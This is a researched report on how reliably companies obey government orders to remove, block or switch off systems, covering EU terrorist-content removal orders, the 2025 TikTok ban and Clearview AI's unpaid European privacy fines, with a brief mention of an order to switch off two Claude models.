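# How reliably firms obey government orders to disable their own systems

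## What counts as obeying an order to disable a system

Governments can order a company to make something it runs unavailable. Police forces order social networks to take down terrorist propaganda, regulators order websites offline, and in June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, was ordered to switch off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. How reliably companies obey depends partly on what counts as obeying. A firm can act within minutes but miss half of what the order named, or remove everything it named along with a good deal that it didn't. Much of the measured evidence concerns online content in the European Union, where the law makes both companies and authorities publish counts. Much of the vocabulary also comes from EU law.

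### Orders and their near relatives

A *disabling order* is a binding official instruction to a firm to remove, block or switch off something it runs. Removal orders under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, on terrorist content online, are a clear example. A national authority, often a police force, sends a hosting company a signed and time-stamped form giving the exact web address of the material, the reasons for regarding it as terrorist content and the routes of appeal. The host then has one hour to remove the material or disable access to it in every member state. The host can challenge the order in court but has no procedure for contesting it before complying, as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) pointed out in a 2026 report based on interviews with 62 experts.

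A *referral* is an official request to review or remove something, which the firm may lawfully decline. The same police unit may send one about the same video, and the host then checks the video against its own terms and conditions. In 2023 EU member states sent hosts 35,164 referrals and 329 removal orders through PERCI, the shared system of the EU police agency Europol, according to figures that FRA cites. Several officials told FRA that hosts answer referrals more readily now that an order can follow. Germany's federal police, for instance, check the host's response to a referral about terrorist content after two working days and issue an order if they need to, as heise's *Combating terrorism* (2025) reported. The share of referrals that hosts accept therefore measures cooperation under a threat, not obedience, and is a poor guide to what firms would do if left alone.

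A *general legal duty* does not specify a particular item. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, a host that learns of illegal material must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. The Council of the European Union's text of the law also rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store. When illegal material stays up under a general legal duty, the host may have refused to act or may never have found it, whereas an order concerns material the authority has already found.

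Anyone may also send a host a *private notice* claiming that an item is illegal. No public authority has ordered the host to act, and the host decides whether it agrees with the claim. A well-argued notice can still put the host's liability protection at risk by giving it knowledge of the illegal item.

Court injunctions are harder to classify. They are binding, and under the Digital Services Act courts can require a firm to end an infringement even if the firm is not liable for it. But the party seeking an injunction is often private, such as a copyright owner or a competitor, and the government may have no view on the matter. This report therefore counts injunctions sought by a public authority as disabling orders, and treats those won by private litigants as useful but separate evidence of how firms respond to courts. If a court suspends an agency's order, a firm that then leaves its system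 on is not disobeying the order.

### What "disabled" can mean

Blocking leaves a system running but stops some or all users from reaching it. *Geoblocking* makes a service unavailable only to users who appear to be in a given country. The firm infers location, usually from a network address, so users can evade the block by routing traffic through another country. Geoblocking can still be full compliance. FRA notes that a host that receives an EU removal order for material its own rules allow may block the material only inside the EU, because the order doesn't apply elsewhere.

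The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Copies that customers already use can keep working after a withdrawal. The Act uses a separate term, recall, for measures aiming to return those copies to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a firm could carry out a recall in the legal sense and still leave systems running.

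Stopping a system means that it no longer runs for anyone, including the firm's own staff. Deleting an AI model would also require erasing every copy of the *model weights*, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Unless an order asks for deletion, a firm that keeps a copy out of reach has still obeyed it. Deletion can even conflict with the law behind an order. For example, a host that erased terrorist content after receiving a removal order could break the regulation it was obeying, which requires hosts to preserve such material for six months for appeals and criminal investigations.

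Who receives the order also matters. An *intermediary* is a firm that others rely on to reach users, such as an app store, a cloud host or an internet provider. The Digital Services Act uses the word more broadly and includes social networks. A government that cannot get a foreign developer to comply can order an app store to drop the developer's app. The store may obey fully while the app keeps working for everyone who already installed it, and the store's compliance doesn't show whether the developer would have obeyed. Intermediaries also tend to have less precise controls. A cloud company may be unable to remove one page without taking down the customer's whole site, which is why the Digital Services Act says authorities should generally send orders to the provider with the technical ability to act against the specific item.

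An order to a social network to remove a user's post is an intermediate case. The network hosts the post and can take it down without anyone's help, so the order is reasonably close to one given to a system's owner. But the network gives up far less by obeying than a company does when it switches off its own product.

### Speed, and when the clock starts

*Speed* is the time from when the firm receives the order to when the system stops being available. Suppose an authority signs an order at 9:00, the firm receives it at 11:00, the first item disappears at 11:20 and the last at 17:00. By this definition, the firm took six hours. The firm could also truthfully report that it acted within twenty minutes, if it counted only to the first removal, and the authority could truthfully complain that the job took eight hours, if it counted from the signing.

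A measure that starts when the host receives an order misses any delay before receipt. Officials told FRA that some large hosts cause such delays by insisting on their own forms instead of Europol's system. For their part, some authorities save up items and send a batch of orders, and the host then has one hour to deal with all of them.

The EU's terrorist-content law records the timing of orders and removals more precisely than most laws. The channel used to send an order must record when it was sent and received, and the host must report when it removed the material. If the order contains manifest errors or too little information, or if the host faces a technical obstacle that is not its fault, the one-hour deadline starts only once the problem is resolved. A removal can therefore come more than an hour after the order arrived and still be on time. The Digital Services Act instead requires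 firms to publish the median time they take to acknowledge orders and to carry them out. A median is the time within which a firm handled half the orders, so it doesn't show how long the slowest ones took, and any stalling would be among those.

### Completeness and over-removal: an example

*Completeness* is the share of what an order covers that the firm disabled. *Over-removal* is disabling things that neither the order nor the law required the firm to disable. Suppose an order covers 200 items, and the firm disables 190 of them plus 70 others that no law required it to disable. Completeness is 95%, and over-removal is 70 items.

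- Completeness: 190 / 200 = 95%.
- Over-removal, as a share of everything disabled: 70 / 260 ≈ 27%.

Completeness and over-removal can each mislead when reported alone, because a firm can easily get a perfect score on either one. Suppose an order lists 200 of the 10,000 items on a service. A firm that shuts down the whole service scores 100% on completeness, but 98% of the items it disabled were not on the list. If the firm instead removes one listed item and stops, over-removal is zero but completeness is only 0.5%.

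The over-removal rate depends on the denominator. The 70 extra items equal 35% of the number listed in the order. If the service holds a million other items, they are 0.007% of those, and a firm defending itself will prefer that figure. The law can also change the result. If 50 of the 70 were exact copies of listed items, and a general duty already required the firm to remove them, over-removal drops to 20 out of 260, or about 8%. Counting also treats every item alike. If the ten listed items still up draw most of the audience, the order largely failed despite 95% completeness. And because those ten items are still up, the order never reached full effect, so any "time to comply" that the firm reports is really the time to its last removal.

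Statisticians call completeness *recall*, and the over-removal share is one minus what they call *precision*. The gap between the two measures can be even wider in real figures than in the invented ones. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight large platforms reported about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. YouTube's figures for user content gave a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the system was usually right when it acted but missed nearly everything it should have caught. YouTube also reported 98.9% accuracy for the system, which is possible because nearly all content is harmless and leaving harmless content alone counts as a correct decision.

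When an order is to switch off one AI model rather than a list of items, completeness has to mean the share of routes to the model that the firm closed. Those routes are its own app, the programming interface that other companies build on, any cloud partner that offers the model, and internal use if the order covers it.

### Good faith

These figures don't show why ten items stayed up. The firm may have missed them, thought the order was mistaken about them, or hoped nobody would check. A firm acts in *good faith* if it tries to achieve the order's purpose. It can still dispute the order openly in court or in public, as long as it carries the order out while it remains in force. The opposite is *formal compliance*, which means meeting the order's wording in a way that defeats its purpose, and a firm can do this without ever objecting to the order.

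Outsiders have to infer good faith from conduct, which is often ambiguous. One host told FRA that it takes material down first and reviews it afterwards. An expert at a larger host described often asking the authority for clarification, especially when the material did not look like terrorism, but mostly having to remove it before the answer came. Such a request can be a conscientious check on a bad order or, where a real defect in the order restarts the deadline, a way to delay compliance. A table of response times would not distinguish between the two.

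### Why the record is lopsided

Much of the data on firms' compliance comes from the firms themselves and is poorly kept. EU platforms report their moderation in a public database, with an entry for each decision, and in periodic summary reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for eight platforms over the same six months and found faults in every platform's data. Snapchat's database entries showed 1,755,538 actions following notices of illegal content, while its summary report showed 2,961. X reported 388,095 such actions in its summary report but had no matching entries in the database. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the two filings, which is probably a better explanation than deceit. None of these counts concerns government orders, but there is little reason to expect the same companies to count orders more carefully. Older figures are even harder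 to compare because formats, labels and categories varied between services until the first standardised reports came out in early 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) acknowledges. A difference of a few points between two firms' self-reported rates is therefore too small to be meaningful.

Authorities' own counts are better, and they appear to show high compliance. The Consumer Rights Protection Centre of Latvia learned of 497 orders against illegal content in 2025, 330 of them about online gambling, and lists 495 as fully executed. In Germany, hosts failed to carry out 0.8%, or about two, of the 245 removal orders that the federal police issued that year, according to heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Officials interviewed by FRA put compliance with removal orders lower, at nearly 90%. Even these numbers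 may depend on what firms report, since under the terrorist-content law the host reports the removal and its time. They also don't show how late firms were or what else they took down.

A compliance rate of 99% is best read as the rate among firms that an authority thought it worth ordering. German removal orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that oversees hosts under this law, attributes the fall to hosts removing more material after a referral (*Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online*, 2026). The statistics on orders therefore miss the quickest and most willing compliance. FRA found that most member states keep orders for urgent material or for hosts known to ignore referrals, so the remaining orders go disproportionately to reluctant firms. But authorities also have less reason to send orders to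 hosts outside the EU with no legal representative there, because those hosts are less likely to respond. Nobody has measured which of these two opposing effects is larger.

Well-known refusals are good evidence of how firms resist orders but no evidence of how often they do, because news coverage has its own bias towards disputes. A company that resists generates court filings and headlines, while one that complies quickly leaves little or no public record. In the interviews and national research behind its report, FRA found no use of the right to challenge a removal order in court.

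Many studies of "compliance" measure how firms respond to private notices or general duties, because there is much less data on orders. Germany issued 245 orders in a full year, while the eight platforms filed 630 million entries in the EU database in half a year, mostly about things they had removed on their own initiative. The studies' findings on over-removal probably apply to orders too, since a firm that takes down lawful material when it is free to refuse has more reason to do so when it could be fined. The findings on how completely firms comply apply much less well, because a host that rejects a private notice may simply disagree with it, which is not grounds for refusing an order.

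## Why firms obey: penalties, reach and the expectation of enforcement

Hosting companies carry out nearly all the removal orders that Germany's federal police send them. A host earns almost nothing from a single terrorist video, so even a small chance of a fine is reason enough to take it down. But the same company might respond differently to an order to switch off a whole product, which puts far more money at stake. Predicting its response requires an explanation of why firms obey.

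### The deterrence account

Explanations of why firms obey usually start with the idea, which the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, that people compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they expect. On this view, a firm ordered to switch off a service compares what it would gain by keeping the service running with the penalty it expects for disobeying.

1. Keeping the service on for another day is worth *g* to the firm. Most of *g* is revenue, but it also includes things like keeping customers who would otherwise leave for a rival.
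2. If the authority punishes the firm for that day, the penalty is *F*. The firm thinks this will happen with probability *p*, so the penalty it expects is *p* times *F*.
3. Disobedience may bring other losses, *L*. The authority might revoke a licence, seize assets or arrest local staff. *L* is also an expected value, already discounted for the chance that none of this happens.
4. The firm obeys when *pF* + *L* is greater than *g*.

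Suppose a service earns $1 million a day, the penalty is $50 million and the firm puts the chance of paying it at 1%. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm keeps the service on unless it stands to lose more than $500,000 in other ways. If the chance rises to 3%, the expected penalty is $1.5 million and the firm switches the service off even if it has nothing else to lose.

The probability *p* is the chance that the authority notices the disobedience, decides to punish it and then collects the money. A service with millions of users can't stay on in secret, so the authority is almost certain to notice. The decision to punish is political and legal. Collection depends on *reach*, meaning whether the firm has money, property or people where the authority can get at them. Reach also determines most of *L*.

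All of these quantities are the firm's own estimates, which outsiders rarely see. This makes the formula too easy to defend, because almost any behaviour fits some value of *p*. It can be properly tested only when one quantity visibly changes while the others stay the same.

### Obeying out of obligation

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey partly because they regard the authorities as legitimate, regardless of the risk of punishment. Scholars of regulation have made a similar argument about companies. Managers and company lawyers may obey an order because they think the authority is entitled to give it and decided on it fairly. They may also value their standing with an authority they will deal with for years.

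Most of the time the two accounts predict the same thing, since most orders are both lawful and enforceable. They come apart in less common situations:

| Situation | Deterrence predicts | Legitimacy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The order stands, but the threat of punishment goes away | The firm switches back on | The firm stays off until the law changes |
| The threat is serious, but the firm thinks the order is unlawful | The firm obeys | The firm resists, or obeys grudgingly |
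| The firm respects the authority, which cannot reach it | The firm ignores the order | The firm obeys |

A firm that damages its standing with its regulator may suffer for it later. If *L* includes every such consequence, the legitimacy account becomes a special case of deterrence, and no evidence could distinguish the two. It is more useful to include a damaged relationship in *L* only when it threatens something concrete, such as a licence or a contract, and then ask whether a sense of obligation explains any compliance that *L* does not.

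### TikTok: one law, several firms

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 to force ByteDance, a Chinese company, to give up control of the video app TikTok in the United States. From 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance had divested, the law barred app stores from offering TikTok to American users and hosting companies from supporting it. Several American companies therefore came under the same law on the same day. For them it was much like a disabling order, because it named the app and set a date. On 17 January the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

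The penalties were enormous. Under the statute, published on govinfo, the US government's document site, a company that breaks the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. TikTok had over 170 million American users, according to Soo (2025), in *TikTok is back in the Apple and Google app stores*. That makes the maximum exposure:

$5,000 × 170,000,000 = $850 billion.

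A company earning $1 million a day from TikTok would have reason to stop if it thought the chance of paying the full penalty was greater than about one in 850,000. But that penalty is a maximum, and no court could collect it from a company the size of Akamai, which delivers web content for other firms. The realistic *F* was therefore smaller, though still large enough to worry a company.

Hosts and app stores faced different exposure. A host could be liable for every user who opened the app through its servers, which would soon mean nearly all 170 million. An app store could be liable only for users who downloaded or updated the app through it, and people who already had TikTok could keep using it. The stores' maximum penalty would therefore have grown more slowly, although automatic updates would have narrowed the gap.

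The maximum penalty rises with the number of users, not the number of days. If courts count each user once, a host that has already served most of them adds little to its potential penalty by serving them again tomorrow. The threat is therefore much weaker after the first violation than before it. Daily fines, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, avoid this problem because the total keeps growing.

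TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of Saturday 18 January, a few hours before the law took effect. Apple and Google removed it from their stores that night. Oracle and Akamai shut off their servers, and TikTok suspended its own American service, according to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*. On Sunday morning Donald Trump, who would become president the next day, posted on social media that he was "asking companies not to let TikTok stay dark!" and promised an executive order to protect them from liability. Oracle, Akamai and Amazon's hosting business, Amazon Web Services, then restored their services. The blackout lasted about 14 hours according to Allyn and Kim (2025), in *TikTok is back online in the U.S*, and roughly 12 according to Brookings.

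Punishment seemed less likely on Sunday than it had on Saturday night, although the statute and the maximum penalty had not changed and TikTok's business was presumably worth as much to the hosts as before. This is about as clean a test of deterrence as real life provides, and the hosts acted as the theory predicts. A person close to TikTok's talks with both the outgoing and the incoming administration told Allyn and Kim that the post gave the hosts the assurance they needed.

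ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* reported that the outgoing Biden administration had already said it would not enforce the ban on Sunday, but the hosts switched off anyway. Their decision is still consistent with an expectation of enforcement, because the government has five years to bring a case. A promise from officials with one day left in office did little to reduce the risk of prosecution, whereas a promise from the next president covered most of that period.

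TikTok's own decision to shut down is weaker evidence of why firms obey. The ban applied to app stores and hosting companies, so TikTok would have lost its suppliers whether it obeyed or not. It also had something to gain from a visible shutdown. Its message to users named Trump and expressed hope that he would help bring the app back.

### Why Apple and Google waited

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February, more than three weeks after TikTok's hosting providers had resumed service. Apple's stated reason for removing the app, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025), was that it is "obligated to follow the laws in the jurisdictions where it operates."

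The law banning TikTok hadn't changed when the app came back. On his first day in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the ban for 75 days. The statute allows the president one extension of up to 90 days, but only if he certifies to Congress that a sale is well advanced and that binding agreements are in place. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that Trump's order made no such claim and did not cite the provision. Apple and Google still held back. They restored the app after Attorney General Pam Bondi told them in writing that the administration would not prosecute, according to sources quoted in *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (Allyn, 2025). Legal experts told Allyn that the two companies could still be breaking the law.

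The Justice Department's letters became public after Tony Tan, a software engineer and Google shareholder, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Engadget's *Here are the letters* reproduces some of them. In one dated 30 January, the department told Apple and Google that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that they could keep serving TikTok "without incurring any legal liability." If they received that letter promptly, they waited two more weeks for further assurance. In another, dated 5 April, the department declared that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them over TikTok and ByteDance's other apps for the periods covered. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing for the legal publication Lawfare, lists ten recipients of the letters, including Microsoft, T-Mobile and LG's American electronics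 business.

Lawyers have strongly criticized these letters. A president has wide discretion over whom to prosecute, but Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* argues that the letters claim a much larger power, to permit what a statute forbids and to bind future administrations to that permission. If the argument is right, the waiver may be worthless in court. Apple and Google went ahead even though their lawyers could presumably foresee this risk.

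The difference in how firms responded to the same law is probably due in part to *g*. The Spokesman-Review contrasted Oracle's lucrative business with TikTok with the minimal revenue that Apple and Google were likely to make from a free app. This seems right about Oracle but may understate what the stores lost. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users couldn't buy the "coins" they spend during live streams while the app was out of the stores, and the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander told Allyn that the two companies were taking a financial hit. Either way, Oracle had more to gain. It was also close to Trump, and within weeks NPR reported that it was part of a group preparing a bid for TikTok's American business.

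None of that explains Akamai and Amazon, which took the same risk on the same day as Oracle. A host's exposure also probably grew faster than a store's. It seems most likely that the companies differed in how much they trusted the promise. "There's no assurance," Rozenshtein wrote that Sunday, and he said the returning companies had "lost their minds." A Justice Department letter addressed to the company by name would also be easier to rely on in court than a post by someone who didn't yet hold office. Apple and Google may have demanded a lower *p* before they acted.

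Trump could not remove all of the risk. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that companies helping TikTok could face shareholder lawsuits, claims under securities law and actions by state attorneys general, as well as federal penalties. These belong in *L*, and Cotton's warning was reasonable, since Tan is suing Google for failing to comply with the ban. Defying Trump's request could also hurt companies. Chander suggested that restoring the app might help Apple and Google stay on good terms with the administration. The formula assumes that the authority wants its order obeyed, but the incoming president was openly asking companies not to obey, so part of *L* counted in favour of restoring the app.

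A defender of the legitimacy account could reply that the companies deferred to the president's authority rather than Congress's. The Justice Department had told them they were breaking no law, and a company might sincerely have believed it. This explanation fits Apple and Google reasonably well, since they waited for official letters, but it fits the hosts badly, since they restored service on the word of a man with no official power. And if firms can choose which of two conflicting authorities to regard as legitimate, the account no longer predicts much, especially as the firms' choice in this case happened to be the profitable one.

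ByteDance transferred the American business on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. The new owners are investors led by Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, according to Briefly's *Apple Blocks US Users From Downloading ByteDance's Chinese Apps*. The change of ownership also ended a separate 2023 ban on using TikTok on federal government devices. The Justice Department concluded in July that the app no longer posed a national security threat, and the White House lifted the device ban on 11 August, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). People who had already installed TikTok could keep using it throughout, except for a few hours in January 2025.

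Unless the waiver holds, a host could in theory still be penalized until January 2031, two years after Trump's term ends, for a service it provided just before the sale. Apple has gone back to enforcing the ban on other ByteDance apps. In March 2026 9to5Mac reported that Apple was blocking American users from downloading several of them, and Apple declined to comment. Apple may have felt obliged to obey the law, since nobody seems to have been threatening it at the time. But it can't earn much from Chinese apps in the United States, so even a slight risk of a penalty would be enough to make it comply.

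### Clearview AI: orders without reach

European regulators want to punish Clearview AI but have difficulty collecting penalties from it, whereas with TikTok the doubt was whether the government would want to punish anyone. Clearview is an American company that gathers photographs of faces from the internet, more than 60 billion by its own count, and charges police forces and other customers to search them. Several European data-protection authorities have decided that this breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and some have ordered the company to stop collecting people's data and delete what it has.

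The French authority sent Clearview a formal notice in 2021, but the company did not answer it and later did not attend its hearing. In October 2022 the authority fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop processing data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete that data. Clearview had two months to comply before a further penalty of €100,000 a day began, SecurityWeek reported. It sent no proof of compliance. In April 2023 the authority added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the daily rate, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Facial recognition*. Greece had fined the company €20 million in July 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Together with Italy's, the fines come to roughly €100 million.

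By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of the fines and apparently hadn't deleted the data either, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia. Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the Greek decision, but an internal document records that no company representative came to receive it. Clearview has no known office, assets or legal representative in the EU, and no treaty lets a European regulator collect a privacy fine in the United States. The Greek authority had never expected to collect its fine, which one official described to Solomon as a strategy of "name and shame."

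For Clearview, then, *p* is close to zero however large *F* becomes, and the company has little to lose in Europe. The gain from disobeying is also unusually large. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that deleting French residents' data is impossible because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. If that is true, full compliance might require deleting most of the database. Clearview has also argued in the British courts that a deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Its claim that deletion is impossible is not entirely consistent, however. Solomon notes that in a separate case Clearview told the Hamburg data-protection authority that it had deleted certain data.

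The company's main argument is that these authorities have no jurisdiction over it. Jack Mulcaire, its chief legal officer, said after the Dutch fine that Clearview has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. The regulation covers some foreign companies, including those that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so the argument depends largely on whether collecting and matching faces counts as monitoring. Clearview never put this argument to a court in the EU cases. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company ignored the decisions there and did not challenge them.

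Clearview appealed only in Britain, where the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal sided with Clearview in 2023, essentially because the company served only foreign law enforcement, which the tribunal held to be outside the law's scope. Slaughter and May's *London calling* explains the reasoning. A higher tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the higher tribunal found that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring people in the UK and that having foreign governments as customers did not exempt it. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal in October 2026.

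Clearview's jurisdiction argument is a serious one, since one tribunal accepted it. Winning on it would also be worth more to the company than avoiding the British fine. Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the Court of Appeal is interpreting the EU regulation alongside the British version. Clearview could therefore cite a win elsewhere, which would explain why it ignores one set of regulators while paying lawyers to fight another.

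Clearview's disobedience fits both the deterrence account and the legitimacy account, because the company also denies that European regulators have any authority over it. A better test would be a company that rejects an order as unlawful but has a lot to lose within the authority's reach. X's clash with Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024 comes closer to that. The Clearview case does show that a large fine has very little effect if the authority can't collect it, and that public shaming did not make up for this in Clearview's case.

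Unpaid fines are weak evidence of defiance. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which oversees many of the largest technology companies in Europe, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so a company that hasn't yet paid may be following the rules. The delay makes a fine less of a deterrent, because a penalty due in several years costs a company less than the same sum today. But companies such as Google and Meta have offices and revenue in the EU, so a court can eventually make them pay.

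Regulators that have been unable to collect fines from Clearview are trying other ways to put pressure on it. The Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using the service, and is investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. France has reportedly sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission, though Solomon doubts that the current American administration would be sympathetic. The administration has reason not to be, since Clearview reportedly holds $9 million in American government contracts and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is one of its main clients.

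Clearview's customers and managers are easier to reach than the company itself. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Austrian law sets criminal penalties for some privacy violations, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. If the case succeeds, Clearview's executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

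## How quickly firms act

Even a firm willing to obey an order needs time to carry it out, and a large job can take less time than a small one. In January 2011, Egypt's internet providers disconnected most of the country in under half an hour. A small hosting company may need a day to delete one file if nobody is at work to read the order.

### Where the time goes

Between an order and its effect, a firm goes through four stages.

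1. **The order reaches someone who can act on it.** An email to a general inbox can wait there for days. Firms shorten this stage by publishing a single address for orders and paying someone to watch it day and night. Authorities can help by making contact beforehand. Under the EU's terrorist-content law they must explain the procedure and deadlines to a host at least 12 hours before sending its first order.
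2. **Lawyers check it.** They need to know that the order is genuine, that the authority has the power to give it and what exactly it covers. A standard form with exact web addresses makes this faster. A rule that the firm must obey first and argue later removes most of the stage, at the cost of some lawful material taken down by mistake.
3. **Engineers or moderators make the change.** Deleting one post takes seconds with a tool that moderators use all day. A whole service may share its login system or databases with products that the firm wants to keep running, so engineers have to work out what else will break. A switch that they have built and rehearsed in advance saves that time, provided the staff on duty have permission to use it.
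4. **The change spreads.** Copies of a deleted page can survive for a while on servers that store popular pages close to users. Firms can set these copies to expire quickly, or send a command that clears them.

The slowest stage usually accounts for most of the time a firm takes to comply. If an authority emails an order at 19:00 on a Friday to a host whose only lawyer reads it at 9:00 on Monday, and a moderator then deletes the file in two minutes, the host has taken just over 62 hours, and a faster deletion tool would have saved at most two minutes.

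### One hour for terrorist content

The best records of how quickly firms comply come from the EU's terrorist-content law, which gives hosts one hour to act on an order. Spain issued its first two orders on 24 April 2023. One concerned a document on the messaging service Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks, and the other an Islamic State video on the Internet Archive, an online library. Both hosts removed the material within an hour.

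By the end of 2023 the European Commission knew of at least 349 orders from six countries, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany sent 249 of them, Spain 62, France 26, Austria eight, and Czechia and Romania two each. Ten orders missed the deadline, all at the same host. The Commission does not name the host, explain the delays or say how long they lasted. It mentions that one host argued it was impossible to carry out an order, but does not connect this with the ten late cases.

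If the other 339 orders were on time, hosts met the deadline in 97% of cases. The true rate is probably a little lower, because this calculation assumes an order was on time unless someone reported otherwise, and only 18 of the 27 member states had sent the Commission information. Germany's federal police sent their 249 orders in the twelve weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, mostly to Telegram, so the EU-wide rate largely reflects how one platform responded to one police force during a crisis.

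Newer figures from the Netherlands are just as high. The consultancy Ecorys, which evaluated the Dutch law implementing the EU rules, found that hosts met the one-hour deadline for virtually all of about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025. The full Dutch report, *Evaluatie Uitvoeringswet verordening terroristische online inhoud* (2026), adds that the Dutch authority, ATKM, used to let delays of a few minutes pass without a penalty. It has since become stricter but had not fined anyone by the time of the evaluation. Officials in other countries told FRA of delays ranging from 15 minutes to, in a few cases, a couple of days. Some of them considered delays of up to 24 hours acceptable, so they apparently don't think all of this material is as urgent as the law implies.

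Member states have sent fewer orders through Europol's system since 2024. Europol's counts, reproduced in the Dutch evaluation, show 1,022 orders in 2024, 681 in 2025 and 372 in the first half of 2026. Referrals rose from 22,346 in 2024 to 45,734 in 2025, and authorities sent another 47,841 in the first half of 2026. The Commission's own evaluation of the law may provide an EU-wide update on missed deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* notes that the Commission promised in February 2026 to conclude that evaluation.

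Hosts act on time partly because of when authorities send their orders. ATKM searches for material only during office hours. One platform told the Dutch evaluators that it keeps staff on duty in several time zones so that it can always meet the deadline, but it had received only a handful of orders from EU countries, nearly all during office hours. There is little evidence about how hosts would respond to orders that arrived at night or on a weekend.

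Most of the delay comes before the host's one-hour deadline starts. Before ATKM sends an order, it gives the police 48 hours to say whether the material is part of an investigation, and treats silence as permission. The material stays online while ATKM waits and prepares the paperwork. A host that then takes the full hour adds one hour to those 48. ATKM keeps no systematic record of how long the whole process takes, so it is not known how long material typically stayed online after officials found it. In 2025 ATKM judged 460 items to be terrorist content but sent 187 orders, partly because hosts had already removed some of the others by the time it finished its assessment.

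### The same content, first as a request and then as an order

A German case from October 2023 suggests that hosts are more likely to act when an order is legally binding. German police found propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and sent the hosts non-binding referrals, but the hosts did not act. The police then issued binding removal orders, six on 16 October, 16 on 18 October and five on 24 October, and the hosts blocked the material in the EU as the law required, according to the European Commission.

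The referrals and the orders came from the same police force and concerned the same content, but only the orders were legally binding. This is better evidence than a comparison of average response rates, because the orders can't have concerned easier material. It isn't conclusive, since each order was also a second request, and some hosts might have complied with a second referral. But the hosts blocked the material only in the EU, which suggests that at least some of them thought their own rules allowed it. If so, they had read the referrals and disagreed with them, and the orders overrode a decision they had been free to make.

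Germany's figures for 2024 show the same pattern. Hosts acted on 87% of more than 17,000 referrals and 96% of 482 orders, according to the Dutch evaluation, which draws on interviews with the German authorities. The nine-point gap probably understates the effect of an order, because orders go disproportionately to reluctant hosts.

Most ignored referrals didn't lead to an order, however. If hosts declined 13% of 17,000 referrals, about 2,200 failed, more than four times the number of orders. This may be partly because the police also use referrals for other criminal content, as heise reported, while the one-hour orders cover only terrorism. A host that declines a German referral may therefore reasonably expect no follow-up.

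Referrals can be faster than orders overall, because an order needs a written justification and, in some countries, approval from another body. Officials told FRA that hosts generally act on referrals within 24 hours, and half of the experts from hosting companies preferred referrals, saying that the formality of orders slows the process down. A cooperative host can act on a referral before an order would have been sent. If the host is uncooperative, a referral causes delay, because the German police usually wait to see whether the host acts on it before they issue an order.

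### Web forms and missing representatives

Some orders are slow to reach the right person because of how the host chooses to accept them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, required authorities to use a web form instead of giving them a direct contact. Spanish officials told the European Commission that they couldn't use the form to send the information a host must receive before its first order. They also couldn't use it to copy the order to the authority in the country where the host has its EU base, which can review the order. The Commission does not report that Meta removed anything late as a result, although some officials told FRA that such forms cause delays. The Dutch authority sometimes has to send the same order through several channels.

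A web form can also help the firm in ways unrelated to obstruction. It puts every order in one queue, in a format the firm's staff know, and makes it harder for an impostor to get content removed with a forged email. But authorities have to deal with dozens of hosts, each with its own form.

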